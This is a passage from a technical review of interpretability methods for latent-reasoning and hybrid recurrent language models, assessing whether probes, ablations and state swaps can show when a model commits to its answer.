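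On GSM8K, several models changed their answer in 10% to 20% of cases or more. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the answer mostly changed in fewer than 10% of cases. Coconut models were generally more sensitive than CODI models, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. The effect varied from step to step, and in several models it peaked at the middle steps.

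These rates are much lower than in the swap study, but the two interventions measure different things. Zeroing a step's vector tests whether the model can answer without it. If other steps hold the same information, the answer stays the same. If the answer changes, the cause may be the missing information or a vector unlike any the model normally produces. Replacing the vector with an average or adding noise gave similar patterns over the steps, which makes the second explanation less worrying. A swap inserts a normal vector with different content, and researchers predict which answer should result. Making that prediction for GSM8K would require knowing which intermediate value each step holds.

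Li and colleagues also measured how changing one step affects predictions read from later steps. In written reasoning, each step mostly influenced the next, but in the latent models, early steps often influenced much later ones directly. This fits the finding that the answer position in the small CODI model reads its value from several steps.

To find when answers become available, the researchers cut the latent phase short after each step and made the model answer. On CommonsenseQA, the share of questions solved rose quickly and levelled off within a few steps, while on GSM8K it often kept rising until the sixth. But this measure counts a question as solved at step 4 if the model gave the right answer at any step up to the fourth, even if it had switched to a wrong one by then. A model that guessed at random among five options at each of six steps would reach 74%. The curves therefore show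 when a correct answer first appears, but the model may commit to it later or not at all.

A third experiment used yes-or-no questions on which the same model gave different answers in repeated runs. At each latent step, Li and colleagues measured the probability of the less likely answer. When they scored the answers in the model's usual format, this probability was low from the start, as if the model had chosen early. When they used a separate probe, it stayed much higher and fell only at the last step. They conclude that the output leans towards one answer before the hidden vectors lose information about the other. The paper describes the probe both as a fixed prompt and as a trained classifier, which makes the difference between the two results harder to interpret. The measure also doesn't show which answer is more likely, so a run that went from 95% "yes" to 95% "no" would score 0.05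 at both ends.

### A puzzle solver that gets stuck

The Tiny Recursive Model is a useful contrast, although it is not a language model. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes it as a single two-layer network that alternately updates a latent state and a proposed answer. Researchers test it on puzzles such as very hard Sudokus. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* reports that its runs diverge within the first few repetitions, depending on their starting point. The network forms a candidate answer early, and the remaining repetitions mostly stabilise it. Failed runs stay at a stable wrong solution rather than continuing to search. Adding noise to the starting answer and making several attempts let the network escape such solutions and greatly improved its results.

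*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) shows a case in which a run returned to the same wrong point after its latent state was disturbed. Changing the input can remove that point.

The outcome of these runs depends on which attractor they enter, which the early repetitions determine. It is unclear whether the same holds for Huginn, whose answers in Luo and Yu's label format were mostly wrong and rarely changed after iteration 24. Running each question from many starting states would help to find out. If all runs of a question gave the same wrong answer, the prompt and weights would determine that answer regardless of the starting noise. If the runs gave different answers, the iteration at which they separated would mark when the model commits.

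## Does finding the answer in the hidden state show that the model has decided?

A probe or lens can often read a model's answer from its hidden state well before the model gives it. This does not show that the model has decided, because in the looped models an answer may be readable at one iteration even though editing it there changes nothing. A claim that a model commits at a particular token and layer should pass tests of prediction, influence and specificity.

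### Three tests for a commitment point

A probe of the state at the claimed point should predict the output on new inputs better than simple predictors that use only the input text, such as one that counts words or looks only at the last few tokens. The comparison has to be with simple predictors because the model computes its state from the text, so a perfect predictor with access to the text would always do at least as well as the probe. If the simple predictors do as well as the probe, the probe may have found only something as simple as a word count.

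In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tests whether a probe can identify the innermost open bracket in strings with two kinds of bracket, at positions where that bracket opened at least eight tokens earlier. The current token alone predicted the right kind in 49.6% of cases, no better than guessing, but simple counts of the tokens so far predicted it in 75.5%. A probe with 75% accuracy might therefore just be using these counts. Jiang built a second test set in which neither the counts nor the last four tokens helped, so predictors based on them scored exactly 50%. On this set, a probe on the third layer of a four-layer Mamba still scored 80.4%.

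To test whether the state at the claimed point influences the output, researchers can change that state and see whether the output changes. A probe only reads the state, so it cannot establish this influence. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, studied transformers that predict symbols from hidden Markov models, and found information in earlier layers that the later computation bypassed. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* similarly reports that, in transformers trained on brackets, probes could read several properties of the bracket structure, but these properties differed in how they affected the output.

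The specificity of an intervention's effect distinguishes controlling the answer from damaging the model. Swapping hidden-state values from a "yes" run into a "no" run should produce "yes", an arbitrary change of the same size should not, and unrelated outputs should stay the same. Rescaling directions in Mamba's layer 20 does not meet this standard because the researchers measured only overall accuracy.

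### The layer where a state is readable depends on the task

If a probe showed where an architecture makes its decisions, that place should stay roughly the same from task to task. Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five kinds on three tasks: parity, permutations (tracking the order of three objects), and counting how many brackets are currently open, up to ten.

The table shows how well a linear probe could read the correct output from the first and third layers. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and each value is the average of four training runs. By the fourth layer, all scores were above 0.9.

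| Network | Parity, layer 1 | Parity, layer 3 | Permutations, layer 1 | Permutations, layer 3 | Brackets, layer 1 | Brackets, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Transformer | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

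The first version of this study, titled *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, described a reversal between architectures. On parity, Mamba and the recurrent networks concentrated the readable state in late layers while the transformer built it up gradually, and on brackets the pattern reversed. The table clearly shows an effect of the task, with every network making bracket depth readable much earlier than parity. The differences between architectures are less clear. On permutations, the transformer looks much like Mamba-2. On parity, the transformer's third-layer score ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 across the four runs, and a single run accounts for most of the GRU's high first-layer score.

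In the first version, Jiang explained the pattern by the kind of computation each task needs, saying that parity and permutations need only a running update, while brackets need a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. Jiang has since withdrawn this explanation. A running update can also track the number of open brackets, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. When Jiang used the proposed grouping to predict where three new tasks would fall, none of the predictions held for both Mamba and the transformer. No one yet has a rule that predicts the readable layer for a new task.

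The training target also affects what a probe can read when the inputs stay the same. In networks trained to output the innermost open bracket, a probe could read this bracket from the third layer with 96.1% accuracy for the transformer and 80.4% for Mamba. In networks trained on the same strings to output the depth, the accuracies for reading the bracket were 54.3% and 50.3%. This contrast did not appear in models with 1.4 billion parameters once Jiang compared them at the same task accuracy.

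How much a component matters also depends on the task. Removing Mamba's short convolution lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on permutations and 6.8 on parity, but had no clear effect on brackets. A finding such as "Mamba settles its answer late" is therefore incomplete without the task and the variable the probe read.

### Where ablation finds the bottleneck

Ablation asks which layer the output depends on. Jiang took the direction that a probe had found, with unit vector $\hat{w}$, and removed it from the residual stream while the model ran:

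$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

In the first version, removing this direction from layer 7 or 8 of Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer trained further on brackets, cut accuracy by roughly 81%. Removing it where the probe worked best reduced accuracy much less. Mamba-130M seemed to have no such bottleneck.

The Mamba result came from a technical error. A Mamba layer returns its own output and the residual stream as separate vectors, and their sum is the stream after the layer. The first analysis fitted the probe to one vector and ablated another. The revised figures below come from probing and ablating the same vector. The loss is the share of above-chance accuracy that the ablation removes.

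| Model, trained further on brackets | Layer where the probe is best | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 12 | 18.6% | 8 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers) | 23 | 3.8% | 10 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M (24 layers) | 24 | 0.7% | 20 | 46.3% |

In all three models, the ablation bottleneck lies several layers below the best layer for reading the answer. The exact sizes are uncertain, with standard deviations of about 20 percentage points across four runs. The correction matters for anyone comparing architectures, because nothing in the output showed that the probe and the ablation used different vectors.

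### Removing a direction without removing the information

Jiang found that the size of the loss does not show whether the model needs the information itself, although a large loss suggests that it needs the direction and a small one suggests that it does not. A new probe fitted to the state after the ablation recovered the original accuracy. For parity in the four-layer Mamba, accuracy was 98.7% before and 98.8% after. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, network and training run, the new probe came within two percentage points of the old one.

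For example, suppose a state stores the answer $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses the first entry. Setting that entry to zero leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the second entry. The output changes if the model's next layer uses the first entry, even though the answer is still in the state. If the next layer uses the second entry instead, the output stays the same even though the model depends on the answer.

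Iterative nullspace projection is a more thorough method. It removes the probe's direction, fits a new probe to what is left, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing many directions damages a model regardless of what they encode, so Jiang compared the result with removing the same number of random directions.

This reversed the finding for parity and permutations. With one direction removed, the four-layer networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance, though that figure is somewhat uncertain because an appendix still gives larger losses for parity. With the whole set removed, they lost between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 3.9% for random sets. Mamba-130M lost 89% on parity after the full removal, against 1.3% for random directions. But that removal stopped at 256 of 768 directions, and probes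 could usually still read some of the answer.

In one run of the four-layer Mamba on parity, removing 23 directions from the last layer left a new probe at 51.4% accuracy, practically chance, but the model lost no accuracy. This is puzzling because normally only a normalisation step and a linear readout follow the last layer. The model may have stored parity in a form that a linear probe cannot read until normalisation changes it, such as the length of a vector.

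Jiang also ran a swap in the trained Mamba-130M, copying the residual stream at the answer position after layer 23 of 24. This restored 97.5% of the difference in the correct answer's score on parity and 98.4% on brackets, so the vector there is nearly sufficient for the output. But only one layer remains after that point, so we can infer little from this about where the answer formed.

### The final answer and the next answer mentioned

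A model that writes out its reasoning poses another problem for probes, because it may name several candidates before it chooses. Suppose it writes "Ada had a key, but she was abroad. Ben was at home, so it was Ben." Just before "Ada", the hidden state has to contain the information needed to write "Ada". A probe that detects a name there might be picking up the next word rather than the model's final answer.

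Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these possibilities by training two probes of the same kind at the same token. One predicted the next candidate mentioned, $M$, and the other the final answer, $F$. They used the token just before the first wrong candidate, and only where the model had not yet named the right one, so $M$ and $F$ always differed. They then compared how far each probe exceeded chance:

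$$\Delta = \left[\text{Acc}(M) - \text{chance}_M\right] - \left[\text{Acc}(F) - \text{chance}_F\right]$$

Chance is higher for $M$ because it is never the right answer, which leaves one candidate fewer to guess from.

The main model, Qwen3.5-4B, is directly relevant to recurrent models because it is a hybrid in which 24 of the 32 layers are recurrent. Qwen's model card lists eight groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Llama-3.1-8B, the other model in the main comparison, is a transformer. The puzzles were artificial, and every candidate appeared once in the same role so that the answer could not be identified from surface cues. The table shows the probe accuracies, with chance in brackets.

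| Model | Puzzles | Next mention | Final answer | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 353 | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 308 | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.575 |

At the last layer of Qwen3.5-4B, the probes could decode the candidate about to appear but hardly anything of the final answer. The state at that layer has to predict the next token anyway, but the probes could already decode the next candidate with 90.6% accuracy at layer 20. They could not clearly decode the final answer at any of the five layers tested.

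Han and colleagues also measured how often the probe identified the final answer around the point where the model first wrote it in its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before that point, the probe was right 18.2% of the time, about chance. Four tokens before, it was right 39.3% of the time, and one token before, 85.7%. Two tokens after the answer, accuracy fell to 38.9%. A decision would presumably not become harder to read once the model had stated it, so this pattern fits a signal for the next word much better.

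None of this proves that the state lacked the final answer. To check the probe's sensitivity, Han and colleagues added the right candidate's vector to the state at different strengths. The probe for Qwen3.5-4B was right 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at about a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% when nothing was added, so it could have missed a very weak signal. It could also have missed an answer stored along other directions.

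The opposite pattern appeared on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where Qwen3-8B, a transformer, wrote longer reasoning and the probe could use all the tokens so far. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next answer letter to be mentioned beat its baseline by 23.0. Even before the reasoning had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was 40.2 points above baseline. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was detecting the model's answer rather than the correct one.

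Qwen3.5-4B showed the same order on MMLU in an exploratory run, so the contrast is not simply between hybrids and transformers. The task, the tokens examined and the probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, and Han and colleagues could not determine which of these differences mattered. They attempted a matched comparison, but the next-mention probes did not learn reliably on the puzzles. In one model, only 2 of 12 such probes reduced their training error. They stress that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is missing. Probes can also overfit. In a separate test, increasingly powerful probes raised accuracy on their training data from 30.0% to 95.9%, while accuracy on new data stayed at chance.

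### Swapping the state before a mention

Han and colleagues planned to test influence by steering. They pushed the state at layer 20 in the direction that most increased a probe's preference for a chosen candidate. They first tried this at the place where the model writes its answer, where it should have worked. The answer changed in none of 400 cases. Because the method failed this check, they drew no conclusion from the steering for or against influence.

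They then ran a state swap, which they describe as exploratory. At the token before the model mentioned candidate B, they replaced the whole layer-20 vector with one from elsewhere in the same response and recorded which candidate the model mentioned next.

| Replacement vector | Donor's candidate comes next | B still comes next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.8% |
| From before a mention of another candidate | 70.0% | 27.7% |
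| From a random token | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| From before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Noise of matching size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

In the last three rows, the first figure refers to the same alternative candidate as in the main swap. The vector clearly controls the next mention, and the effect is specific, since noise and a vector from another mention of B changed almost nothing. Han and colleagues point out that success here is close to expected, because the vector just before a name has to contain what later layers need to produce that name.

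The final answer changed in 0.5% of runs with the main swap and 0.3% without one, or about two changes versus one in 397 runs. Han and colleagues had not set a threshold for a negligible effect in advance, so they do not conclude that the final answer is insensitive to the vector.

The design is another reason for caution, because both vectors came from the same response, which had one final answer. If the layer-20 vector carried that answer, the donor vector would too, and the swap would leave the answer unchanged. A better test would take the donor from a run of a similar puzzle with a different final answer and check whether the swap makes the model give that answer.

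The swap also left most of the model's memory unchanged. According to the layout on the model card, layer 20 is an attention layer with 15 recurrent layers below it and nine above. Replacing its output at one token affects what the nine layers above write to their recurrent states at that token. It does not change what any layer had already stored from the puzzle and the earlier reasoning, so the model could recompute the answer from that information. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about commitment in the recurrent state itself.

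### How a swap can mislead

A swap can change the output through a mechanism that normal runs don't use. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2024 for swaps restricted to a subspace, which Jiang says can change the output through a dormant parallel pathway. Consider a state with three entries, $(r, d, p)$, and a model that answers "yes" when $r + 2p$ is positive. In normal runs, $r$ and $d$ are both 1 for "yes" and both −1 for "no", and $p$ is always 0. So $r$ alone determines the answer in these runs, although $d$ always matches it.

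Now swap only the component along the direction $(0, 1, 1)$ from a "yes" run into a "no" run. The two runs differ in $d$, so they differ along this direction, and the swap adds $(0, 1, 1)$ to the state. The result is

$$(-1, -1, 0) + (0, 1, 1) = (-1, 0, 1)$$

and $r + 2p$ is now 1, so the answer flips to "yes". The swap looks like a success, but it worked by giving $p$ a value that it never has. The entry that normally decides, $r$, was not involved. To guard against this, a researcher can check whether the new state resembles those the model visits, and whether each part of the swapped direction varies in normal runs.

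A swap can also fail to change the output even when the state carries the answer. For example, if a model answers "yes" when $r_1 + r_2 + r_3$ is positive and all three entries are 1, replacing any one entry with −1 leaves a sum of 1, so the answer stays "yes". Replacing any two makes the sum −1 and flips the answer. A researcher who replaces only one entry at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters. This is probably why the late latent steps of the looped models gave a null result.

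Hybrid models have many such parallel routes. The answer may be in the recurrent state, the stored attention entries, the last few inputs to a short convolution, or the text the model has already written. Some tasks require two of these at once. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves, for limited numerical precision, that a Qwen-style hybrid can solve a task combining parity with retrieval in a constant number of written steps. Gated DeltaNet alone has no similar solution, and attention alone needs a number of steps that grows with the size of the problem.

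Replacing all the states at once avoids false null results, but it can't show where the model commits to an output, because the model then continues the donor's run and its output always follows the donor. It is more informative to find the smallest set of states that makes the output follow the donor, along with evidence that the model uses this set in normal runs.

### The case for probes as forecasts

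Researchers who use probes can reply that a forecast can be useful without identifying a cause. If a probe reliably gives the model's final answer halfway through its reasoning, a program can stop there and skip the remaining computation. Han and colleagues cite work by Boppana and colleagues and by Scalena and colleagues that uses early readouts in this way. Only the test of prediction matters for this purpose. The ratio that tracked the collapse of accuracy in affine networks is useful in the same way.

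The MMLU result supports this reply. The final-answer probe scored far above its baseline and also predicted the model's wrong answers. It did much better than copying the last option mentioned, which scored only 17.5 points above baseline. A stricter comparison would use a separate model that guesses the answer from the question and the reasoning so far. If that model did as well as the probe, reading the hidden state would be faster or more convenient but would give no earlier warning.

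A probe that predicts the final answer is reliable only where the relationship it learned still holds. Just before a model reaches a conclusion, the next candidate it mentions is usually its final answer, so a probe trained there may learn to predict the next mention instead. If that probe is used earlier to decide when to stop the model, it could stop it just before it names a candidate that it would have gone on to reject. The probe could make this error and still have high average accuracy if such moments were rare in the test data. Probing for the next mention at the same tokens would reveal the problem with little extra effort.

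Forecasts also can't establish whether the model has irreversibly committed to an output, because even a probe that is right in every recorded run has been compared only with the continuations that occurred.
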